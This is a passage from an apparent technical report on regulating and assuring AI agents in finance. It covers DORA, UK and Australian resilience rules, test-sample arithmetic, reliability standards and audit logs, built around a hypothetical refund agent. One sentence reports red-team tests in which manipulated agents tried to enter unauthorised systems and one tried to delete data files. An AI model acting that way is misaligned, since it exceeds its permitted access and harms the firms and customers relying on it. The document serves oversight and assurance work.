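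For banks and payment firms, DORA extends the reporting rules to payment-related incidents "whether ICT-related or not" (ICT means information and communication technology). A bank would therefore have a weak argument that a model's bad judgement about refunds is a business mistake and not an incident in its computer systems. The same argument has some force for an agent that gives poor investment advice, because DORA's general definition of an incident depends on the security of those systems.

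The bank must send a first notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. It must send a fuller report within 72 hours of the first notification, and a final report within a month of the fuller one.

#### Suppliers of suppliers

A bank must keep a register of its technology contracts. Where a supplier supports a critical or important function, the contract must include precise performance targets, rights to inspect and audit, and exit terms. The bank's AI agent may depend on a software company, which depends on a model company, which rents computers from a cloud provider. The bank has a contract only with the software company, so it needs that company to pass these obligations down the supply chain.

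European authorities can also directly supervise technology suppliers that they designate as critical. Their first list, from November 2025, had 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but none that mainly develops AI models.

### The British and Australian rules

The UK's rules, from the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), start with the services a firm provides to customers. The firm must identify its important business services and set an impact tolerance for each. Since 31 March 2025, it has had to be able to stay within those tolerances in "severe but plausible" scenarios. Each tolerance must include a length of time, and the firm can add other measures, such as the number of customers affected or the value of wrong payments. The FCA's guidance on scenarios includes the corruption or manipulation of critical data,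 so a firm cannot assume that every disruption is an outage.

Australia's CPS 230, a standard from the prudential regulator APRA, requires firms to set three limits for each critical operation: the longest disruption they will tolerate, the greatest loss of data they will tolerate, and the lowest level of service they will accept while working by other means. The last limit is valuable for agents because a bank that uses one to settle complaints must decide in advance how many complaints its employees should be able to settle if the agent breaks down.

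| | EU: DORA | UK rules | Australia: CPS 230 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Binding since January 2025 | Binding since March 2022, with full effect from March 2025 | Binding since July 2025 |
| Unit | Function | Important business service | Critical operation |
| Limits the firm sets | Recovery time and recovery point | Length of disruption, plus other relevant measures | Length of disruption, data loss, minimum service |
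| Tests | Yearly; threat-led tests about every three years for selected firms | Severe but plausible scenarios | Yearly continuity exercise, with severe but plausible scenarios |

CPS 230 comes closest to covering resilience in the full sense, because it addresses both the level of service during a disruption and the return to normal. It also requires a firm to tell APRA within 24 hours if a critical operation is disrupted beyond the tolerance the firm has set. The UK rules are easier to adapt to wrong actions by AI agents, since a firm can set a tolerance in pounds. In all three systems, firms choose most of their own numbers, so two banks that both comply may offer very different protection.

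### What supervisors said about agents in 2026

Supervisors wrote a lot about agents in 2026, but mostly in non-binding texts. Canada is closest to a new requirement. Its Guideline E-23, on model risk, takes effect on 1 May 2027 and expressly includes AI. In *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, Friesen (2026) wrote in July that banks and insurers had less than a year to prove how their AI makes decisions. E-23 calls for a model inventory and a risk rating for each model, with autonomy as one factor. It is not a statute, but the Canadian supervisor, OSFI, examines firms against it. A separate guideline, E-21, covers recovery. It uses tolerances for disruption, and OSFI expects firms to have tested all critical operations by September 2027.

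By contrast, US bank supervisors revised their guidance on model risk in April, but it is not enforceable and leaves out agentic AI, according to Quartz (2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title follows a presidential order that renamed AI, and the framework covers ordinary AI systems. It directs attention to the consequences of an agent's failure, and notes that a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal text. For the OCC, resilience includes detecting, containing and remedying an agent's failures while critical business continues.

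The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the OCC's framework does not establish supervisory expectations for banks. A bank therefore cannot breach the framework, although the framework may shape what an examiner asks.

*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that three US regulators were already asking banks in private whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing for better recovery plans. These accounts come from unnamed people and don't specify what answer would satisfy a supervisor. Many banks may not have a good answer. *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026) covers a study by Wolters Kluwer,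 which sells compliance software to banks and so has an interest in the finding.

#### The Financial Stability Board's consultation

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries created after the 2008 crisis, cannot bind banks. It published draft practices for adopting AI on 10 June and invited comments until 22 July (FSB, 2026). The draft's controls for agents included an identifier for each agent, prohibited actions, double authorisation of financial transactions, audit trails and emergency stops.

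Several respondents wanted firms to prove that such controls work. Stephen T, an individual respondent, cited the draft's admission that remedying an agent's actions "can be difficult or impossible" and asked for tested deactivation. Certavixx Technologies' *Response to Consultation* argued that firms should not be able to offset some weaknesses, such as an untested emergency stop or the lack of an unalterable audit trail, with good results elsewhere. The company also complained that none of the draft's case studies showed a control under stress.

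The argument for such a minimum is convincing. The bank's agent could earn a high average score through accuracy and documentation while nobody knows whether its stop button works, and the bank cannot keep wrong payments within any tolerance if it can't stop them. The argument against is that a fixed list suits a large bank better than a small insurer with one low-risk agent. GFMA, a trade group for financial markets firms, welcomed the draft's recognition that firms can adapt the processes they already have.

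The final version of 15 October kept that flexibility. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists its 12 practices, which remain voluntary, and describes a life insurer's tests in which people manipulated agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. But the FSB tightened its advice on agents, and firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB also dropped a recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees", on the grounds that agents do not reason as people do. This seems an improvement, because a manager who thinks of an agent as an employee may expect it to hesitate before doing something odd.

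#### The Dubai paper

*Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper by the Dubai Financial Services Authority (DFSA) and a Cambridge research initiative, examines resilience along four dimensions: speed, reach, authority and trust. The DFSA regulates firms in Dubai's international financial centre. The paper's opening pages state that it is not guidance or policy.

Speed concerns whether a firm can fix a weakness before an attacker uses it. Reach concerns hidden dependencies. For example, a bank with five suppliers may find that all five use the same model. The FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, raised a similar concern in an August letter, urging firms to prepare for disruption that hits many of them at once (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*).

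Authority and trust bear more directly on refunds. Authority concerns whether a firm controls the outcomes it intends as well as the actions it permits. An undeserved £150 refund is below the shop's £200 limit, so it is permitted even though the outcome is wrong. For trust, the DFSA sets the goal of "trusted recovery", which means restoring confidence in identities, data and transaction records along with the service. An agent that is back online with an unreliable list of payments has not reached that goal.

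### Why uptime misses the refund agent's worst failure

Suppose the shop's agent handles 100 complaints an hour, day and night. At 09:00 on Monday an employee loads a faulty returns policy, and the agent starts overpaying six customers an hour by £45 each. Nobody notices until 15:00 on Tuesday. The shop then switches the agent off, corrects the policy and restarts the agent at 17:00. By then 180 customers have been overpaid a total of £8,100, and staff settle the last case at 17:00 on Friday.

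The agent's uptime over a 30-day month is 99.7%. The only recorded downtime is the two hours the shop spent fixing the problem, so the shop would have scored 100% if it had left the agent running.

Galletti (2026) warns banks in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* that an agent's unexpected actions can be hard to spot and that the resulting problems can compound while the agent keeps acting. In dependable computing, this still counts as a failure because the service was incorrect from 09:00 on Monday.

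A recovery time depends on when the clock starts and stops:

| From | To | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is switched off | It restarts | 2 hours |
| The first wrong refund | The agent restarts with the right policy | 32 hours |
| The first wrong refund | Staff settle the last affected case | 104 hours |

If the recovery time objective is four hours, the shop meets it on the first measure and misses it on the other two. An assessor should ask for all three, because the two-hour figure covers only the technicians' work and excludes the 30 hours when nobody had noticed the problem.

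Setting the impact tolerance in pounds exposes the fault better. Suppose the shop tolerates at most £5,000 in wrong refunds from one fault. The agent was losing £270 an hour, so it passed that limit after about 18.5 hours, at 3:30 on Tuesday morning. Dividing the tolerable loss by the hourly loss gives the deadline for detecting the fault and stopping the agent. If the agent had overpaid every customer by £45, the deadline would have been 67 minutes.

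A cap on total refunds would probably not have helped. If most complaints end in a refund of around £60, the agent correctly pays out several thousand pounds an hour, so an extra £270 is easy to miss. The shop would have had to check a sample of decisions against the policy often enough to find a 6% error rate well within 18 hours.

### What a recovery point means for payments and emails

A recovery point objective depends on the firm being able to restore an earlier copy, which works for data inside its own systems. The shop could restore its order database to 09:00 on Monday, but it would lose 30 hours of records, most of them correct, and all 180 wrong payments would remain in customers' accounts.

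Restoring a copy can cause new failures. Suppose the order database breaks at 14:30 and the shop restores the copy from 14:00. The agent paid 40 refunds of £60 in that half-hour, but the restored database lists those complaints as open, so the agent may pay the refunds again, for another £2,400. The shop would meet a one-hour recovery point objective even if this happened. A reference number tied to each order would let the payment service reject the duplicates, but only if the harness produces the same number the second time.

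For this reason, the shop's list of refunds needs a recovery point close to zero, or the shop must rebuild the list from the payment service's records before restarting the agent. DORA similarly requires financial firms recovering from an incident to check and reconcile their data so that it agrees between systems.

Different effects also need different definitions of recovery:

| What the agent did | Can the shop undo it? | When the shop has recovered |
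|---|---|---|
| Made a wrong entry in the order database | Yes | The entry agrees with the payment service's record |
| Saved a wrong note in its memory | Yes, though decisions based on the note remain | The note is gone and staff have reviewed those decisions |
| Sent a wrong refund | Only through another payment, often with the customer's cooperation | The money is back, or the shop has accepted the loss |
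| Sent a wrong email | No | The customer has a correction, and the shop has dealt with any harm |

A more useful recovery point for an agent would be the latest time before which the shop has checked every external effect against the outside system and either corrected each error or accepted the loss. DORA, the UK rules and CPS 230 do not define this measure, but an assessor could ask for it. At 17:00 on Tuesday the agent was running correctly, but its recovery point was still 09:00 on Monday, with 180 refunds and £8,100 in doubt. The recovery point did not catch up until Friday.

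Some emails cannot be put right, such as one that sends a customer's address to a violent former partner. The tolerance for these is zero, so the shop has to act before the email leaves, by requiring approval or holding messages for a while. A hold only helps if somebody notices the fault quickly. If the agent sends one email per complaint, a ten-minute hold would have stopped about 17 of the 3,000 emails it sent between Monday morning and Tuesday afternoon.

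## How conventional software is assured and how much testing can prove

A loss tolerance limits how much the shop may lose to wrong refunds. Before approving the agent, an assessor also wants to know how often it will pay a wrong refund. For decades, engineers and auditors have asked how often ordinary software will fail. Some set a target failure rate, some demand evidence about how developers built the software, and others audit the controls around it.

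### Target failure rates in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the main international standard for functional safety, meaning the safety that depends on electronic equipment and software acting correctly. Suppose an agent controls a household's heating, and a separate thermostat switches the boiler on whenever the pipes are close to freezing, whatever the agent decides. That override is a safety function. Engineers work out how much risk it has to remove and give it a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest.

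The scale depends on how often the function has to act. According to *Control systems*, a guide from the UK's workplace safety regulator (HSE), a function in low-demand mode acts no more than once a year. Its target is a probability of failing each time it has to act. In high-demand or continuous mode, the target is a rate of dangerous failures per hour. The industrial safety equipment makers PR electronics and Pepperl+Fuchs reprint the standard's bands.

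| Level | Low demand: probability of failure on each occasion | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | ≥ 10⁻² and < 10⁻¹ | ≥ 10⁻⁶ and < 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | ≥ 10⁻³ and < 10⁻² | ≥ 10⁻⁷ and < 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | ≥ 10⁻⁴ and < 10⁻³ | ≥ 10⁻⁸ and < 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | ≥ 10⁻⁵ and < 10⁻⁴ | ≥ 10⁻⁹ and < 10⁻⁸ |

The refund agent handles 100 complaints an hour. If it got one in 1,000 wrong, it would fail once every ten hours on average, a rate 10,000 times the upper limit for SIL 1. The standard counts only dangerous failures, and wrongly refunding £45 is not dangerous. Still, a shop might be happy with an error rate several orders of magnitude higher than the rates safety engineers work with.

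The level is a target, and engineers have to show that the equipment meets it. For hardware, they can calculate a failure rate from the record of similar parts. Software does not wear out, so IEC 61508 prescribes methods of design, review and testing that become stricter at each level. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, called it "astonishing" that the standard's users still did not agree on what they could claim about a system built with those methods. A SIL certificate for software is therefore good evidence of how its developers worked, but weaker evidence of how often it fails.

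### Evidence about development in DO-178C

DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, contains no target failure rate. The US standards body RTCA published it in 2011, and aviation authorities accept it as a way to gain approval. It assigns each program to one of five levels according to the worst effect its failure could have, and the level sets the objectives it must meet. Level A, for software whose failure could bring down an aircraft, has 71 objectives. Level D has 26, and level E, for software whose failure would not affect safety, has none.

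Many objectives concern tracing. Developers must link each requirement, in both directions, to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. If the shop's harness had to meet this standard, one requirement might be "reject any refund above £200 that has no approval number". The developer would link it to the function that makes the comparison, and to tests at £199.99, £200.00 and £200.01, with and without an approval number. The developer could then find any requirement that has no test and any code that serves no requirement. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

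The aviation software standard DO-178C leaves out mathematical models that predict reliability from development data. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the drafters' view that available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood and Strigini had paraphrased the position of the previous edition, DO-178B, more critically. They wrote that the rules require a very low failure probability and, since nobody can prove it, adopt some other, insufficient method. They record that some people called this a caricature. The safety record of airliners supports the aviation approach, but there is little hard evidence of how much each practice contributes to it, so it is difficult to say which practices could be omitted when assuring an AI agent.

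### Control audits and SOC 2

A software company that sells to other businesses is more likely to hold a SOC 2 report, a type of audit report defined by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. An accountant examines the company's controls for security and, if the company chooses, for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers whether suitable controls existed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

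Suppose one control requires an employee to approve every refund above £200. For a Type 1 report, the auditor looks at the written rule and the setting in the harness. For a Type 2 report, the auditor might also pick 25 of these refunds from the past six months and check whether each one was approved.

The auditor does not normally decide whether the customers deserved those refunds. The closest criterion is processing integrity, which covers whether processing is complete, accurate and authorised, but a company can leave it out of the audit. A company could therefore receive a clean report on security while its agent overpaid six customers an hour. An assessor should check which criteria and systems the report covers before relying on it.

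### How many trials a claim needs

To estimate the failure rate of the agent itself, a tester has to count its failures. Suppose the shop will accept an agent that gets fewer than 1 in 1,000 complaints wrong. If the agent handles all n test complaints correctly, how large must n be to show that it meets this standard?

1. If the agent fails on each complaint with probability p, it handles one correctly with probability 1 − p, and n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.
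2. An agent as bad as the limit should have little chance of passing. For a confidence level C, that chance may be at most 1 − C, so (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C.
3. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(1 − C). Since ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For 95% confidence and a limit of 1 in 1,000, this is 2.9957 divided by 0.0010005, or 2,994.2, so the tester needs 2,995 complaints. Three divided by the failure rate is a good approximation at 95% confidence.

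If the agent fails once, the tester has to add the probability of exactly one failure, np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, to the left side of the inequality in step 2. The number of tests required for the same claim then rises to 4,742.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 |

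The tester must decide how many failures to allow before the test starts. Suppose a company plans 2,995 trials with no failures allowed, sees one failure, and extends the test to 4,742 trials with one failure allowed. An agent that fails exactly 1 time in 1,000 would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it has had two chances to pass. If the company changes the agent's instructions to fix the mistake, the count starts again, since the earlier trials tested a different agent.

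The 95% means that an agent exactly at the limit would pass the test only one time in twenty. It does not mean that an agent that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough. An agent can also be better than required and still be likely to fail the test. One that fails on 1 complaint in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 complaints without a mistake. A provider that expects to pass therefore needs an agent that fails far less often than the limit allows.

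The same formula applies to control audits. If an auditor checks a random sample of 25 refunds and finds an approval for every one, the rate of missing approvals could still be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence.

At 100 complaints an hour, the agent would finish 2,995 trials in 30 hours and 29,956 in twelve and a half days. Checking its decisions takes longer. If an employee needs five minutes for each one, the smaller test takes 250 hours to check and the larger one about 2,500, more than a year's work for one person. Employees also miss some mistakes, and if they notice only half, the tester needs 5,990 trials with no mistakes found, instead of 2,995, to support the same claim.

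### When trials are not independent

The formula assumes that trials are independent. Testers of agents often break this assumption by running each task several times, which is a sensible way to measure consistency. But if the agent misreads the rule on foreign-currency orders, it will probably do so again on the next run of the same complaint, so the second run adds less information than an independent trial would.

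Statisticians who survey households have the same problem, because members of a household resemble each other. They correct for it by multiplying the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r. In agent testing, m is the number of runs per task and r is the correlation between the results of runs on the same task. With five runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The tester then needs 8,985 runs, or 1,797 different complaints with five runs each, to support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000. At a correlation of 1, repeat runs on the same complaint add no evidence.

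This is an approximation for rare failures. A test without failures also gives no information about r, so the tester has to take it from earlier tests in which the agent failed. If the aim is only to bound the failure rate, it is simpler to run 2,995 different complaints once each.

Even different complaints can produce linked failures. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the example of a self-driving car that meets a sudden change in conditions and makes a series of mistakes. A first failure can also make further failures more likely by corrupting a program's internal state, as when an agent writes a wrong note into its memory.

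Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analysed 479 occasions on which test cars from four companies dropped out of autonomous mode on Californian roads. Waymo's monthly counts had about twice the variance that independent events would produce. Its rate seemed to be improving slightly, but once Pan and colleagues allowed for the extra variation, the trend was indistinguishable from no change.

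### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

In 1993, two papers argued that testing could not establish the failure rates that aviation and nuclear regulators wanted. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, makes the case mostly with arithmetic. Flight software might be required to have a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in ten billion hours. On average, it would take more than 1.1 million years of testing to see a failure with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

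Fixing faults and extrapolating the improvement may not shorten testing enough to be practical. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, almost every input still failed after the first fix, and after six fixes fewer than 1 in 1,000 did. By extending that trend, they calculated that the program would need 23 fixes to meet the requirement for flight software. But the later faults are so rare that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

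*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examined testing, models of reliability growth, redundant designs and arguments from good practice. According to Littlewood and Strigini's later summary, each method ran into limits as the requirement became stricter. Combining the methods supported stronger claims, but these often fell several orders of magnitude short of the requirement. A regulator could then refuse the system, accept it with limited confidence, or openly set a less strict requirement for its early years. Littlewood and Strigini preferred an honest decision about acceptable risk to claiming more than the evidence could prove.

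A simple calculation supports their caution. Suppose an assessor starts with no idea of the refund agent's failure rate and treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n correct decisions with no failures, the probability that the next n will all be correct is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is about one half when n is large. So after 2,995 correct decisions in a row, the assessor has only about a 50% chance of seeing the next 2,995 all come out correct.

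Both 1993 papers concern ultra-high reliability requirements, but people often apply them to less demanding ones. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that others credited them with a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, when they had only shown how much evidence each claim needs. They added that faster computers had made much longer tests feasible, which made doubts about the test equipment and the method of deciding which answers are right more important. For the refund agent, testing can support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and may support 1 in 10,000 if the shop can afford to mark the answers. To meet even SIL 1, the agent could fail on no more than one complaint in ten million, and the tester would need about 30 million trials.

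### Using evidence from before the test

The first 1993 argument assumes that the tester knows nothing about the program, but assessors usually know something. They may have inspected the design or seen an earlier version work well for years. Bayesian methods can combine such evidence with test results, but it is difficult to do this without introducing unjustified optimism.

Salako and Zhao describe a cautious version, conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence justifies, and the method then fills in the rest in the least favourable way. Suppose the assessor has a confidence θ, before the test, that the refund agent fails at most 1 time in 10,000. In the worst case, the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 if that belief is right and only just above 1 in 1,000 if it is wrong. After n correct decisions, the confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in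 1,000 is then

θ(0.9999)ⁿ / [θ(0.9999)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(0.999)ⁿ]

| Confidence before the test | Correct decisions needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |

Good prior evidence can therefore shorten the test by almost three quarters, while weak evidence does not shorten it at all. (The 95% here is the assessor's probability that the claim is true, which is not quite the same quantity as before.) For an agent, 90% would be hard to justify. The obvious source of evidence is its predecessor's record, but if the new version uses a different model, the assessor needs a reason to think that record still applies.

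In this simple calculation, a single failure reduces the worst-case confidence to zero. This is because the assessor's entire prior belief could be that the agent never fails, which one failure disproves. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), confidence can grow again after failures if the assessor divides the initial belief among at least three ranges of failure rates, which requires more evidence before the test.

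Salako and Zhao also found that, if trials may be correlated, a record with no failures sometimes gives less confidence than a record with a few. This seems to be because an unreliable system whose failures come in long runs can work perfectly for a long time before the first such run, while a few isolated failures are evidence that the system recovers. Long runs of failures are a realistic worry for an agent with persistent memory, and a tester can reduce that worry by starting some trials from a clean memory and others from a copy of the live one.

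Most of the risk from a certified system can come from the chance that the evidence for its safety is wrong. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of one in ten million per flight, and the other 10% have a probability of one in a hundred. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of about one in a thousand, nearly all of it from the models for which the analysis was wrong.

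The same calculation applies to refunds. If an assessor is 90% sure that the agent fails 1 time in 10,000, and thinks it could otherwise fail 1 time in 100, the overall failure rate is about 1 in 900. Strigini suggests adding a backup claim that holds even if the main one is false. If separate evidence showed that the agent could not be worse than 1 in 1,000, the overall rate would fall to about 1 in 5,000. Safe operation under strict monitoring also reduces the doubt over time, which is a good argument for giving an agent a small share of the complaints first.

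### Proof and diverse designs

A mathematical proof covers every input at once, so it avoids the sample-size problem where it is available. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that designers have to build a system with proof in mind, because proofs are only manageable if the design suits them. The shop's £200 limit suits proof well, and a developer could prove that the harness never sends a payment request above it without an approval number. Nobody can prove that "the agent applies the returns policy correctly", because a proof needs a precise statement of what is correct. Proofs can also rest on false assumptions, such as that the agent has no other route to the payment service. Littlewood and Strigini regretted in 2011 that nobody collected data on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

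The remaining option is to combine several imperfect systems. Suppose three separately written programs vote on each output, and each fails on one input in a million. If they fail independently, two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli point out that this result depends entirely on the assumption of independence, and that confirming independence for such rare events would take as long as testing the whole system. In the best-known experiment on this assumption, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

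Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. They add that diversity can still help a great deal, and that Airbus's flight-control systems had apparently had no critical failure where they used it. But nobody can say how much it helps in a particular system. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together. A second agent that checks refunds is therefore a poor safeguard if it runs on the first agent's model. One with a different model should be better, though an ambiguous returns policy may cause both to make mistakes.

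Littlewood and Rushby found a way around the problem for systems that pair a complex channel A, which will sometimes fail, with a channel B so simple that it may be perfect. Either channel can bring the system to a safe state. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where the main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code and the backup was hard-wired.

The probability that both A and B fail on a given demand is at most pA × pB, where pA is the probability that A fails on that demand and pB is the probability that B contains any flaw. The two can be multiplied because B either has a flaw from the start or does not, regardless of which demand arrives. The bound is conservative because it assumes that a flawed B fails whenever A does. But assessors do not know pA and pB exactly, and their doubts about the two may be linked, so the full argument needs further steps.

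Suppose the refund agent's model wrongly asks for a payment above £200 in 1 of 100 complaints, and the assessor puts the chance of any flaw in the limit check at 1 in 1,000. If both figures are correct, the shop makes such a payment in at most 1 of 100,000 complaints. Showing this by testing the agent alone would have taken about 300,000 trials. But the bound does not cover undeserved refunds below the limit.

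An employee who approves large refunds is a much weaker second channel. HSE puts an operator's probability of failing to act correctly in a well-designed control room at about 1 in 10, or 1 in 100 with exceptional care. Those figures are for alarms in industrial plants and may not apply to refunds, but an assessor would need evidence before assuming that shop staff do better.

Nuclear regulators combine several of these replies. According to *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the best claim anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system is one failure in 10,000 demands. Even that claim requires two separate lines of evidence, one from excellent development and the other from a searching examination by people independent of the supplier. ONR also highly recommends statistical testing. It warns inspectors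 about operators who add up small reliability claims for several weak systems, because a shared fault could defeat all of them. The same warning applies to a company that surrounds an agent with half a dozen filters and calculates their combined reliability as if each failed independently.

### Which assumptions hold for an agent

All these methods rely on assumptions that are usually reasonable for ordinary software. In the shop's system, these assumptions hold much better for the harness and the payment software than for the agent as a whole.

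| Assumption | Ordinary software around the model | The agent as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed specification | Holds | Holds for hard limits, not for judgement |
| Repeatable behaviour | Mostly holds | Does not hold |
| Tracing to code | Holds | Breaks off at the model |
| Controlled changes | Holds if the company manages its releases | Holds only for a frozen configuration |
| Known profile of use | Holds in part | Holds in part, and not against attackers |

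A tester needs a specification to decide what counts as a failure. The rule about £200 is enough for the harness, but the agent's specification is a returns policy in everyday English together with consumer law, and two experienced employees may disagree about a scratched kettle. If they disagree on 2% of complaints, a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 has no clear meaning. The shop can limit the claim to cases with an agreed answer and say so. It also has to decide whether passing a doubtful case to an employee, as Pan and colleagues recommend when an agent lacks the information to decide, counts as a success.

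Repeatable behaviour matters most after a repair. In most ordinary software, if a test failed before a fix and passes after it, that is good evidence that the fix worked, although faults that depend on timing are a familiar exception. An agent may decide differently each time, and repeated runs can measure how much its decisions vary. If it failed on a particular complaint one time in five, it would pass a single retest 80% of the time without any repair. By the sample-size formula, the developer would need 14 consecutive passes to be 95% confident that the failure rate had fallen below one in five. Random variation does not by itself invalidate a statistical test, as long as the overall failure rate stays constant.

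Tracing under DO-178C works for the harness, since a developer can point to the lines of code that enforce the limit. For the model, a developer can trace a requirement only as far as a sentence in the instructions. Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise does not help, because a single complaint runs nearly all of the program that operates the model. An assessor can still ask for a link from each requirement to its instruction and its tests, which would reveal any untested rules.

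In ordinary software, developers control changes by numbering each version, and a new version goes live when somebody releases it. An agent can also change without a release, through a model update or its own memory. Pan and colleagues conclude that evidence "expires" when the model, the documents it draws on or its tools change. They ask companies to record each change and retest whatever it affects. It is easy to work out what a change to a payment function affects but very hard to do the same for a change of model, so a new model probably has to go through the whole test again. If the model changes every month and a test of 29,956 complaints takes twelve and a half days, the shop has evidence about its current agent for little more than half of each month.

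A failure rate also depends on the mix of cases, which reliability engineers call the operational profile. Suppose the agent fails on 1 in 20 foreign-currency complaints and on nothing else. If such complaints make up 1% of the test, the measured rate is 1 in 2,000. If the shop then expands abroad and their share rises to 20%, the rate becomes 1 in 100, although the agent has not changed. The harness receives a narrower range of inputs, mostly structured requests for tools, but the model writes those requests, so their mix can change when the model does. Fraudsters are a harder problem because they choose their inputs. A rate measured on ordinary complaints is a poor guide to how often the agent will fail once somebody finds a wording that makes it fail and sends it a hundred times.

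## What an audit trail must contain and how it can be trusted

A failure rate describes an agent's decisions in general. To decide whether a particular refund was right, an auditor needs a record of what the agent did in that case and a reason to trust the record.

### The five parts of an audit verdict

Nian and colleagues start from the verdict that an audit should produce, which they write as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). In the shop's case:

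- s is the action under audit, such as a refund of £350
- c is the context, including earlier attempts and approvals
- ν is the finding under a stated policy, either "comply" or "violate"
- r is the responsible party, often a chain that runs from a tool through the agent to a person
- σ is the guarantee that nobody has changed the record

The parts depend, in order, on action recoverability, lifecycle coverage, policy checkability, responsibility attribution and evidence integrity. A record can meet four of these conditions and fail the other. For example, a detailed log that any administrator can edit lacks evidence integrity.

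### A log of one refund

Suppose a customer writes that a £350 coffee machine arrived with a cracked tank. The price is above the agent's £200 limit, so an employee must approve the refund. The agent asks a second agent to examine the customer's photos, and the payment service does not respond at first.

A good log would begin with the facts that hold for the whole run:

- Complaint C-8812, order 5521
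- Refund agent 4.2, harness 1.9, tool descriptions version 8
- Model name and exact version
- Instructions version 31, returns policy version 12
- Authority: the head of customer service lets the agent pay up to £200 alone

The entries follow. The full log would also keep the text that the model read before each request.

| Entry | Time | Who acted | Action and arguments | Result | Linked to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
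| 1 | 10:02:05 | Refund agent | Open complaint C-8812 | Opened | Authority above |
| 2 | 10:02:07 | Refund agent | Look up order 5521 | Coffee machine, £350 | – |
| 3 | 10:02:11 | Refund agent | Ask photo agent to assess two photos | Accepted | – |
| 4 | 10:02:19 | Photo agent | Assess two photos | "Tank cracked" | Delegated in 3 |
| 5 | 10:02:24 | Refund agent | Request £350 refund to original card | Held: above £200 | Limit rule, version 3 |
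| 6 | 10:09:40 | Employee E-17 | Approve £350, order 5521, original card | Approved | Approves 5 |
| 7 | 10:09:41 | Refund agent | Pay £350, reference RF-5521 | No reply in 30 seconds | Approval in 6 |
| 8 | 10:10:11 | Harness | Look up RF-5521 at payment service | Not found | Checks 7 |
| 9 | 10:10:12 | Refund agent | Pay £350, reference RF-5521 | Confirmed | Retry of 7, approval in 6 |
| 10 | 10:10:20 | Refund agent | Email customer, text attached | Sent | – |

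Programmers keep ordinary application logs to find faults. For this run, such a log might hold only four lines: the order look-up succeeded, a refund request timed out, a refund request succeeded, and an email went out. In this example, each line gives the action, result and time, but not the actor or the arguments.

Nian and colleagues define seven metrics for deciding whether a run is auditable. To apply them, suppose the ten entries record everything that happened and fall into five phases: investigation (1–4), approval (5–6), payment (7), recovery (8–9) and notification (10). Suppose also that the shop has four rules: an employee must approve any refund above £200 before payment, no order gets two refunds, the agent must call the order look-up before the payment service, and emails go only to the customer concerned.

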